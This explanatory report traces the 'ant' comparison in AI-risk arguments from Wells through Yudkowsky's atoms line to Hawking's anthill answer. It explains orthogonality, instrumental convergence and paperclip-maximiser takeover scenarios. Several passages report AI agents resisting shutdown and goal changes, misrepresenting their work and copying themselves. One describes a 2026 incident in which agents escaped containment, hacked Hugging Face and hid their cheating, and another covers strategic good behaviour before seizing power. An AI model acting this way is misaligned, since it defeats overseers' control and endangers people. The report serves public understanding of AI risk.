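# Ants, anthills and the claim that AI could destroy people without hating them

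## What do the warnings about ants and AI say?

People who warn about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence often compare humanity to ants. They use the comparison to illustrate the claim that a capable enough AI could destroy people without hating them. It might do so in the course of some other project, much as builders destroy an anthill on their site.

Three statements of the claim are well known. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are made of atoms it could use for something else. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking told a questioner on Reddit that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. Tegmark (2015) reproduces the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. The entrepreneur Elon Musk made the same comparison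 using a road instead of a hydroelectric project, in remarks that appear in the Space.com article *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*. In this report, an "ant image" is any comparison of people facing such an AI to ants in the way of a human project. Yudkowsky's sentence uses the same reasoning without mentioning ants.

The claim is about what could happen if someone built an extremely capable AI system whose goals took no account of people. It does not include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build one.

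### The Terminator picture

Many people who hear these warnings already have a different idea of dangerous AI, which comes from films. In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from 2029 explains how civilisation ended. Skynet, a computer network that the US military trusted to run its defences, became intelligent, judged all humans to be a threat and started a nuclear war. Its machines then rounded up the survivors in extermination camps. When a human resistance is close to victory, Skynet sends a cyborg assassin back to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill the woman whose son will lead the resistance. In the 1991 sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 one August morning in 1997. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires missiles at Russia to provoke a retaliatory strike.

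The Terminator picture is the popular idea, drawn from the films, that machines will turn on humanity and wage war. Someone who reasons from it will expect a dangerous AI to become conscious, come to hate its makers and fight them with armies of robots.

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a primer from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, argues that AI could be dangerous without consciousness, robots or hatred. A pedestrian run over by a driverless car is no better off if the car feels nothing. Without robots, a superhuman AI could still use an internet connection to outwit financial markets, or to pay people to do its bidding without their knowing it. Even without hatred, an AI that is very good at reaching its goals is dangerous whenever those goals conflict with human ones.

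Writers at AISafety.info concede slightly more to the films. In *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, they accept that an AI might quickly become much more intelligent, act more on its own initiative and learn more about its own situation. It might even behave well for strategic reasons until it had a chance to seize power. But they see no reason why these changes should all happen together in a single awakening, or why any of them should make the AI conscious.

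### Superintelligence, goals and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and invention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the standard high, and counted general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. Deep Blue, the chess computer, fails his test because it was good at only one thing. So do corporations and the scientific community. They manage feats that no individual could, but Bostrom considered them too loosely integrated to count as intellects at all. (One cannot, as he observed, have a conversation with the scientific community.)

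Politicians have since used "superintelligence" in a weaker sense. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill that the American legislators Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, applies the word to any system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only matched human performance would not be as far above people as people are above ants, so the ant comparisons depend on Bostrom's stronger sense of the word.

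In these warnings, a system's goal is whatever outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards, and the word implies no feeling or consciousness. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose path is most simply explained by saying that it has the goal of hitting a target. The missile is dangerous to the person it is chasing whether or not machines can really want anything.

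An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. This can happen without ill will, because people find it hard to specify exactly what they want. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, illustrate the difficulty with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found he could not eat. Bostrom pointed out that the creators of a superintelligence might also deliberately build it to serve only themselves, which would leave it misaligned with everyone else.

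### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of a misaligned superintelligence is one that makes paperclips, which comes from the same 2003 paper by Bostrom. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a goal system, and the resulting superintelligence has the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

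According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to give an AI this goal and because it carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. If even a goal this dull could lead to catastrophe, an AI would not need a wicked goal to cause one.

The example depends on two claims that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. Both rely on the distinction between final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else.

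The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. He claimed that more or less every point on the graph describes a possible agent, but he allowed some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might have no room for a very complex goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

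Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom used for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could have the highest degree of that skill and apply all of it to making paperclips. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who hold that a true superintelligence could also reason about ethics and its own goals, and that this would be enough to avert the catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals are possible, not which ones engineers will produce, although Bostrom thought that a simple goal such as calculating the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build in than a concern for human welfare.

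The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The paperclip maximiser illustrates this reasoning.

- It will make more paperclips in future if it is still running, so it has reason to avoid being switched off.
- It will make more if it still has the goal of making them, so it has reason to stop anyone from editing that goal.
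- Greater intelligence and better technology would let it get more paperclips out of the same materials.
- More matter and energy would let it make more paperclips, almost without limit.

The argument changes very little if the AI's goal is to calculate decimals of pi or count grains of sand instead of making paperclips. It doesn't depend on a survival instinct. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason, and compared these instrumental goals to filing a tax return, which many people do without having a drive to do it. In adversarial experiments, present-day AI agents have resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) explains this behaviour in the same way, as the pursuit of goals by systems that have tools and some awareness of their situation.

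Giving an AI a smaller goal protects people less than it seems to. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using the resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

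He also limited the claim. An agent may gain little from expanding if it lacks easy ways to gather resources and make them useful, or if it has rivals of similar power. The drive to acquire resources is strongest in a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious competitor. The ant images are based on the same situation, since ants do not compete with civil engineers.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), in a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes Yudkowsky's version of the point: the maximiser does not hate you, but your atoms could become paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. That cost is the paperclips it gives up by not using your atoms. The maximiser in effect compares how many paperclips it can expect if it keeps cooperating with people with how many it can expect if it destroys them. It cooperates while the first number is larger, and an observer might well take it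 for friendly. It stops cooperating when the second number becomes even slightly larger. Bostrom concluded from this that a system's good behaviour does not guarantee safety if it behaves well only as a means to something else.

### Malice, indifference and instrumental hostility

"It would not hate us" can describe more than one attitude, and ants are useful for telling them apart.

A child who burns ants with a magnifying glass for the fun of seeing them shrivel is showing malice, which is wanting another's harm for its own sake. A builder who lays a foundation over a nest without ever looking down is showing indifference, which is giving another's welfare no weight, for or against. A householder who finds ants in the kitchen and lays poison is showing instrumental hostility, which is harming someone deliberately, but only because it serves another goal.

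If the ants in each case had moved away the night before, the child would be disappointed, because the ants were the whole point. The builder's day would be unchanged. The householder would be delighted and wouldn't need to buy poison.

Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by the score *G* + *wA*, where *G* measures the success of its project, *A* is the ants' welfare, and *w* is the weight it gives to that welfare. A malicious agent has a negative *w*, so its score rises as the ants suffer, even if its project gains nothing. An indifferent agent has a *w* of zero. The householder's *w* may also be zero, or even slightly positive, since people can feel sorry for ants and still poison them. The householder differs from the builder in *G*, because the householder's project is to rid the kitchen of ants, while the builder's is to lay a foundation, which killing ants does not advance.

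Killing without malice can still be deliberate. A householder chooses a bait that ants will mistake for food, puts it where they will carry it back to the nest, and checks the next morning that it has worked. The householder plans the killing and deceives the ants without hating them. The dam and road examples bring to mind a builder who kills ants incidentally, but the theory behind them also covers deliberate killing. Bostrom wrote that an agent with a goal like calculating pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, and added in a footnote that human beings might be such threats and are certainly physical resources.

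Judging by its motives in the films, Skynet is more like the householder than the child, despite its reputation. In the 1984 film it attacks because it regards all humans as a threat, and in the sequel it attacks when its operators try to turn it off.

An incident from 2026 shows the same combination on a far smaller scale, in systems well short of superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. Nothing in that account suggests that the agents hated Hugging Face. But they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions, so the intrusion was hardly an accident.

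## Where did the idea of harm without hatred come from?

The comparison between people and ants is older than the computer. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in England and easily defeat the army. Near the end, on Putney Hill, the narrator meets an artilleryman who no longer thinks of the invasion as a war. The artilleryman says that people are now "just ants", and that men and ants don't have wars. He explains that ants build cities and have their own wars and revolutions until men want them out of the way and remove them.

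The artilleryman is mainly talking about power. He wants to convince the narrator that fighting is useless and that the survivors should hide in the drains under London. But comparing people to ants also gives the Martians a motive other than hatred, since men who clear away ants usually just want the ground. In Wells's opening chapter, the narrator had already asked readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, given what humans had done to the bison, the dodo and the people of Tasmania. In their conversation on the hill, the two men also recognise that people differ from ordinary ants in being "eatable ants", because the Martians feed on human blood.

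*The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's 1978 radio series and 1979 novel, opens with a local council about to knock down Arthur Dent's house for a bypass. The same day, aliens called Vogons demolish the Earth to make room for a hyperspace route. They have no patience with complaints because the plans have been on display at Alpha Centauri for fifty years. Adams was making fun of bureaucracy by giving the planet the same treatment as the house. The Vogons are too bad-tempered to be purely indifferent, but dislike of humans is not their reason for destroying the Earth.

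The physicist Michio Kaku, talking about alien civilisations, asks his audience to imagine an anthill in a forest and a ten-lane superhighway being built next to it. He thinks the ants would not understand what a superhighway is or what its builders want, and he suggests that people might be just as unable to recognise an advanced civilisation close by. His point is about incomprehension, and the road in his example runs beside the anthill without harming the ants.

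None of the three was writing about AI. The passage containing Yudkowsky's line cites none of them, so they may not have influenced it despite the resemblance.

### Yudkowsky's earlier versions

Yudkowsky was already arguing in 2001 that people feared the wrong things about AI. He wrote the near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) for the Singularity Institute, the non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however capable it becomes.

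He worked through the example of a punch in the nose. A man's hands form fists before he has thought about it, but a young AI may conclude only that it had better not stand there next time. To think of punching back, it would have to work out that you hit it on purpose, that you were aiming at it as a whole rather than at one component, and that hitting back would change how people behaved in future. Humans skip this reasoning because evolution gave them an instinct for retaliation, and complex instincts do not appear in software by themselves. An AI might still retaliate if it calculated that doing so served its goals, but it would feel no need to.

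He treated rebellion the same way. He argued that humans resent low status because their ancestors lived in tribes where politics decided who got the food and the best mates, and that an AI has no such ancestors. He predicted that even an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about how humans had had their time, because only "Evil Hollywood AIs" do that.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows what he thought people should fear instead. An AI whose task is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in number theory, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. He presented this as a story a sceptic might tell, but he was fairly hopeful, because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI has done something unfriendly. He thought the problem might go away if programmers could build an AI that fully understood how people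 make that judgement.

The other example is in a footnote about an AI that controls a city's traffic. If it treats congestion as bad in itself, and not because people want to get to places on time, it might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic. Such an AI would be "an ordinary, everyday traffic controller" that had never considered that running people over is bad, rather than a fanatic who thinks traffic matters more than people.

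The traffic example is closer to the anthill than to Yudkowsky's famous line, because the pedestrians are in the way. In the Riemann example, which he later developed, people are part of the matter that the AI converts into something else. In the 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he imagined an AI that had learned to make humans smile and ended up tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

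### The draft and the printed chapter

The line comes from the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". A draft was circulating by early June 2006. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2006) quoted Yudkowsky's announcement of it in a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers*. Yudkowsky called the chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links to it from *Creating Friendly AI*. The line is in the draft of 31 August 2006. The institute's Korean translation, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향* (Yudkowsky, 2006), has the same date.

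Yudkowsky's draft has the wording that most people know, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". The version published in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, has "The AI neither hates you, nor loves you". Both give the same reason, that you are made of atoms the AI can use for something else. The draft wording probably became better known because the draft was easier to get. Yudkowsky put it on his website under a licence that let anyone copy it unaltered, and he invited readers to blog about the page.

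In the chapter, the line comes at the end of an argument about speed. Neurons are slow, and each operation in the brain uses more than a million times the energy that physics requires. Yudkowsky concluded that a computer could in principle think a million times faster than a person. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in about eight and a half hours.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that such a mind would still have to wait for slow human hands to act for it. All of human civilisation is locked in a box and can affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. The people in the box would put all their ingenuity into building faster arms. For an AI, he thought, the faster arms might be molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things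 by handling individual molecules.

Yudkowsky sketched one way an AI could build molecular machines. The AI works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes, which no one could do in 2006. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a very primitive molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones. This might take a week. Yudkowsky admitted that this was only a route he had thought of himself. He supposed he would find a better one if he had more than 19,000 years to think, which is what a week amounts to at a million times human speed.

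Nanotechnology suited his argument partly because its raw material is everywhere. The machines could use atoms as precise, ready-made parts to build copies of themselves. Readers therefore see atoms described as building material a page before they reach the famous sentence.

1. An AI with this technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and nobody would be able to oppose it.
2. The AI's goal determines the new arrangement.
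3. If the goal takes no account of what happens to living things, the AI has no reason to choose an arrangement that preserves them.
4. People are matter too, so the AI can use them along with everything else.

Yudkowsky added that by the time you finished thinking "I should do something", you would already have lost. An AI in this position would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. There would be no war like the one in the *Terminator* films, for much the same reason Wells's artilleryman gives.

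### The attack on imagining AI as human

The line is also part of a longer argument in the chapter against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in things that are not human. Yudkowsky first asked why people everywhere have the same basic emotions. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so the trait will work too rarely for natural selection to have much effect on it. Complex adaptations such as human emotions therefore have to be nearly universal in a species.

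Because other people have the same emotions as you, you can predict them fairly well by imagining yourself in their place. The method fails with minds that have a different origin, but people use it anyway. Yudkowsky's example from film was Agent Smith in *The Matrix* (1999), a computer program that is cool and expressionless until it interrogates a human prisoner. Then it tells him how much humanity disgusts it, and its face shows ordinary human disgust. He also described old science fiction magazine covers whose artists drew giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, presumably without asking why a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

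He also had some experimental evidence. In a 1996 study by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, people who firmly believed that God could attend to many things at once retold stories as though God had to do one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in place of God, and made the same kind of mistake, though less often. The study shows people giving a computer human limitations, but it doesn't show them giving it human hatred.

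Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Natural selection lies outside this map, yet it still produces complicated machinery. He wrote that it is not friendly and does not hate you, "nor will it leave you alone". This passage comes seventeen pages before the sentence about atoms and has nearly the same structure. In both, he ruled out kind and unkind feelings, then warned that the process will affect you anyway.

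Natural selection is a better introduction to the idea than any film, because it has wiped out species without hating them. The comparison is imperfect, since the AI in Yudkowsky's argument plans extremely well, which natural selection cannot do.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also warned against arguments that sound similar to the famous line. He imagined someone reasoning that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The mistake is to infer what an AI will do from what it could do, without considering its motives. He listed "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, so we should not build one" as an example of the same fallacy if the step about motives is missing. His reasoning about atoms avoids the fallacy because it applies only to an AI whose goal takes no account of people. When the line is quoted alone, readers can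 easily take "the AI" to mean every AI.

### What the sentence claims

The sentence consists of two denials and a reason. The first denial, that the AI does not hate you, is aimed at people who expect Skynet, and the second at people who expect a very intelligent machine to be kind. Without the second denial, a reader could accept that the AI does not hate them and feel reassured.

In the score *G* + *wA* from the previous section, *G* is still the success of the project, but *A* now stands for human welfare instead of the ants'. Suppose using your atoms would raise *G* by *g*, after subtracting the effort of collecting them, and lower *A* by *a*. The AI scores higher by using your atoms whenever *g* is greater than *wa*.

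If the AI hates you, *w* is negative, and it may take you apart even when doing so sets its project back. If it loves you, *w* is large and positive, and your atoms are safe unless they are enormously valuable to it. Denying both sets *w* to zero, so the AI uses your atoms whenever *g* is even slightly above zero. The last part of the sentence gives a reason to think that *g* is above zero but doesn't prove it, because the claim is only that the AI *can* use your atoms. Critics have asked whether it would ever be worth the trouble.

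The phrase "something else" leaves open what the atoms would be used for. The chapter's example of a badly chosen goal comes from Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that value it above everything. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces.

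In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy would be able to tell a smiley face from a human one. He is surely right about that, but an AI could know the difference and still have a goal that tiny pictures of smiley faces satisfy. Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection that the AI would know its makers hadn't meant this. Knowing what they meant helps only if the AI's goal is to do what they meant. Hibbard gave a better reply in his mailing-list message. He described a newer design in which people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of human happiness as it learned.

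Yudkowsky's famous sentence doesn't mention ants. Elsewhere in the chapter he compared people to insects to make a point about power, observing that stories about hostile AI avoid opponents powerful enough to squash the heroes like bugs. Just after the famous sentence he compared people to wolves, which cannot understand how a gun works. This is close to Kaku's point about incomprehension.

The more important difference from the ant images is that people in Yudkowsky's sentence are material, whereas an anthill on a building site is an obstacle. An obstacle is a problem because of where it is, so if the ants leave before the bulldozers arrive, *g* falls to zero and the builder has no further interest in them. The builder might even move the road, if that were cheap enough. Material is still valuable after it moves, so someone who gathers ants to eat will be disappointed to find the nest empty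 and may well go looking for them. The child with the magnifying glass would be disappointed too, but unlike the child, the person gathering food has no wish to see ants suffer.

Wells's Martians treat people both as obstacles, sweeping them aside like ants on a building site, and as material, by eating them. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that people could survive by keeping out of a superintelligence's way. That could work if people are obstacles but is less likely to if they are material. Even then, an AI with easier sources of atoms might not bother to pursue them.

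### Later uses of the line

The institute soon published a version of the argument that didn't mention atoms. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice". It dismisses the idea that AIs would develop a primate's resentment of low status, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. It argues that the more plausible danger is that people need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for those resources. A superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes.

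In this version, people die because the AI takes something they depend on, not because it uses them as material or removes them as obstacles. The argument no longer assumes that the AI would want human bodies, which are a very small part of the matter on Earth. It assumes instead that the AI would take so much energy that too little would remain to keep people alive.

In March 2016 Yudkowsky restated his argument as four claims and asked Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. The first was that AIs are not automatically nice, which covered the original line's point that the AI does not love you. The second, called instrumental convergence, restated the rest of the line, with "paperclips" in place of "something else". The third was that AIs might gain abilities very quickly, or end up far more capable than people, or both. The fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical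 problem.

Caplan agreed with the second claim. He also accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, but he thought this a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice, including humanity. He disagreed mainly with the third claim. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could suddenly race ahead of everyone else, and he saw no reason to find either of Yudkowsky's scenarios plausible.

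Yudkowsky replied in the comments that nobody could forecast when such an AI would arrive. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years after an AI could pass an unrestricted hour-long test of every human ability that fits into an hour.

Caplan thought there was some chance of dangerously "un-nice" AIs, but only because governments would build them on purpose, and they scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist. This is hard to reconcile with his one-word answer accepting the second claim, that an AI need not hate anyone to be dangerous. A commenter called John pointed out that this claim seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, without any malevolent government.

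In 2019 the British science journalist Tom Chivers used the first half of the line as the title of a book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. The book is about Yudkowsky and the community around him that worries about AI, and it brought the line to people who were unlikely to read an academic volume on global catastrophes. The title is almost comforting by itself, because it leaves out that the AI doesn't love you either and can use your atoms for something else. The paperback was retitled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, after Douglas Adams.

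Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they don't think AIs will necessarily be malicious or that a superhuman AI would need malice to do harm. In the book, they make this claim after arguing that AI companies cannot reliably give their systems the goals they intend, and before arguing that humanity would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI.

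The first of these arguments now rests on how companies build AI. In the chapter, training a neural network was only one way programmers might end up with the wrong goal. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems in general as grown rather than engineered. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and nobody chooses its goals directly. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy. Those people's descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that has learned to make people express approval might, once it had more power, drug them to make them express happiness. This is much the same failure as the smiley faces, which also began with a machine trained on signs of human happiness.

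The book uses orangutans as its example of harm without hatred. Most people bear orangutans no ill will and would prefer them to thrive, other things being equal, but people destroy their forests because they want the land. In the formula, *w* is slightly above zero, but the orangutans still lose their habitat.

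## How did Hawking use the dam and the anthill to answer the Terminator question?

When a teacher asked Stephen Hawking about the Terminator on Reddit, he chose ants as his example. Hardly anyone feels guilty about ants, though many readers already feel guilty about orangutans.

Reddit calls its question sessions AMAs, for "ask me anything", and guests usually answer live. Hawking had motor neurone disease and wrote by picking words from a screen, at about 15 words a minute according to UPI, so the moderators of the site's science forum ran his session in two parts, starting on 27 July 2015. Darrow (2015) reported that day in *Here's your chance to ask super-genius Stephen Hawking (almost) anything* that users would post questions and vote on them, Hawking would choose some, and the moderators would post his answers once he had written them. The answers appeared on 8 October. CNNMoney's *Stephen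 Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* reported more than 9,000 questions and eleven answers, while UPI reported nine answers.

The session was mainly about AI. Early in 2015 Hawking had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Shortly before that, he had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race. He did not give a motive, so readers could easily assume one from the films.

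### The teacher's question

The teacher taught AI, machine learning and robotics, and every class had what the teacher called "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher would argue that the media had exaggerated the dangers of AI and that software has no motives, feelings or evil in it. In the teacher's view, the real danger was that AI, like any complex code that nobody fully understands, may behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Students who had read about Hawking and Musk disagreed, because the press presented both men as believers in "evil AI", though the teacher knew that the open letter made no such claim. The teacher asked Hawking how he would explain his beliefs to the class, and whether it was naive to dismiss the layperson's evil AI.

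The teacher had also described the software as "(ruthlessly) trying to optimize a function that we ourselves wrote". Such an optimiser is dangerous because it is good at a job that someone has described badly. Unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases, such as a driverless car mistaking a white lorry for the sky, is a different danger. Better engineering should reduce such mistakes, but it could make a ruthless optimiser more dangerous. Hawking agreed with the teacher that evil was the wrong thing to fear, and then wrote about the danger of software that is good at a badly described job.

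### The answer, sentence by sentence

Hawking's answer, which Tegmark reproduces, is six sentences and 111 words long. At 15 words a minute, he would have needed more than seven minutes to enter it.

Hawking begins by telling the teacher "You're right" and adds that the media often misrepresent what people say. This puts the blame on the press, so a student who believed in evil AI can give up the idea without feeling foolish.

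Hawking's next line, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", is the one most reports quoted. People normally want more competence, and he explains only afterwards why it could be a risk.

Hawking says in the third sentence that a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and that "we're in trouble" if those goals aren't aligned with ours. The first claim is true almost by definition. Most of the disagreement about AI risk concerns the second, and Hawking gives the teacher no reason here to think that the goals will be misaligned.

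The anthill appears in the fourth sentence, where Hawking writes, "You're probably not an evil ant-hater who steps on ants out of malice". He applies the question's word "evil" to the teacher, where it sounds absurd. He wants the teacher to accept that one creature can destroy another without hating it. The example makes this point faster than an argument about the psychology of machines would, because everyone knows how they feel about ants and nobody has met a superintelligence.

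He then puts the teacher in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project, with an anthill in the region to be flooded. It is harder to think badly of someone supplying clean electricity than of someone running a casino or an opencast mine. With either of those, a reader could have blamed greed and still believed that only bad people do this kind of harm. The flooding also helps make the point, because it kills the ants without anyone having to step on them.

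Hawking ends the sentence with "too bad for the ants", which is about what most people would say, but a reader who agrees has accepted the drowning of a whole colony.

People often say "too bad" when they are slightly sorry, so Hawking's engineer may have a *w* just above zero in the earlier score, *G* + *wA*. The anthill is still flooded, because moving the dam would lower the engineer's score by far more than *wa*, the small amount by which the ants' loss lowers it. Hawking's example therefore covers an AI that gives people too little weight, as well as the AI in Yudkowsky's line, which gives them none.

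Hawking first mentions humanity in the fifth sentence: "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants." Until then, the reader has been the engineer. A reader who has just agreed that nobody would cancel a dam for an anthill can't easily expect a superintelligence to cancel its own project for people, at least if the comparison is fair. Skynet chooses to attack, but Hawking's verb "place" describes something people might do to humanity by building the wrong kind of AI.

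Hawking ends by asking the teacher to encourage students to think about how to ensure AI's "beneficial use" as well as how to create it. "Use" is a slightly odd word here, because people use tools, and his example compares AI to an engineer.

### What the example changes in the Terminator picture

Hawking's example most obviously changes the motive. Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, whereas the dam engineer has nothing against the ants in the valley, which threaten nobody.

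Hawking's anthill example also has no war. The human resistance in *The Terminator* is close to winning, and the film depends on the audience believing that it could. Ants can't resist a reservoir or even find out that people plan to build it. Hawking thought the gap between people and machines might become at least as wide as the gap between ants and people. In another answer he described an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, and said it might produce machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

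Someone who wants to save the anthill has to reach whoever is planning the dam, preferably before construction starts, and get the ants' survival written into the requirements. Soldiers and better weapons wouldn't help, because there is no war. Unlike the ants, people will write the first set of requirements themselves, which is why Hawking cared so much about timing. He told a recent AI graduate that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, but that learning to make it beneficial might take decades. Research should therefore start now and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

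In other answers, Hawking described a danger that the anthill leaves out. One questioner asked whether an AI would have the will to survive that evolution gave living things. Hawking replied with the instrumental convergence argument, citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and warned that an AI's drive to acquire resources could cause problems for "humans whose resources get taken away". A biologist objected that AI had not been through billions of years of selection for reproduction, so there was no reason to expect it to compete with people as a rival species would. Hawking agreed that it was a mistake to expect an AI to have the goals of an evolved creature, but repeated Omohundro's argument in the same words.

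In these answers people suffer because an AI takes what they need, as in the 2010 paper from Yudkowsky's institute, and not because they are in the way of its project, like the ants. An AI with a drive to survive would also have a reason to pay attention to anyone who could switch it off, while the engineer has no such reason to notice ants.

### Who thought of the anthill?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told almost the same story to the journalist David Pogue. It appears in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, excerpts from their conversation that Scientific American published to accompany Pogue's October 2015 column.

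Tegmark first asked Pogue whether he would stomp on an ant on the sidewalk just for kicks, and Pogue said no. Then he asked Pogue to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric plant that would bring green energy to a large region of the United States. Just before turning the water on, Pogue discovers an anthill in the middle of the flood zone. Tegmark explained that Pogue would not be "an evil ant-killer". His goals weren't aligned with the ants', and he was more powerful than they were.

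This version is a little harsher than Hawking's, because the engineer finds the ants in time to stop but floods them anyway. It also states plainly that the engineer's power matters as well as their goals.

The dates suggest that Tegmark told the story first. A blogger had copied Pogue's column, *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* (2015), by 22 September, sixteen days before Hawking's answers appeared. The column draws on Pogue's interview with Tegmark, which must have taken place even earlier. But Hawking had been choosing questions and writing answers since late July. He was also a scientific adviser to Tegmark's institute, so either man could have heard the example from the other.

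The Future of Life Institute's own version is on its undated page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The anthill appears there twice, in the introduction and in a section on myths that the institute also publishes separately. The page mentions a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and SwissCognitive (2017) reposted the page's opening on 21 September 2017, so the institute probably wrote the first version between those dates. All four versions end in very similar words.

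| Version | Date | The project | The closing wish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tegmark in Scientific American | Interview before 22 September 2015 | "this big hydroelectric plant" | that "we don't end up being those ants" |
| Hawking on Reddit | 8 October 2015 | "a hydroelectric green energy project" | "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants" |
| Future of Life Institute, introduction | Undated, probably 2015 to 2017 | "a hydroelectric green energy project" | "never place humanity in the position of those ants" |
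| Future of Life Institute, myths section | Undated, probably 2015 to 2017 | "a hydroelectric dam" | "avoid placing humanity in the position of those ants" |

The introduction follows Hawking's answer so closely, including the phrase "evil ant-hater", that one must be based on the other or both on a shared draft. Tegmark almost certainly wrote the myths section, since its author writes as "I" and the same passage appears in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). That section also has a livelier version of Hawking's remark about timing, in which "some programmers drinking Red Bull" switch on the AI.

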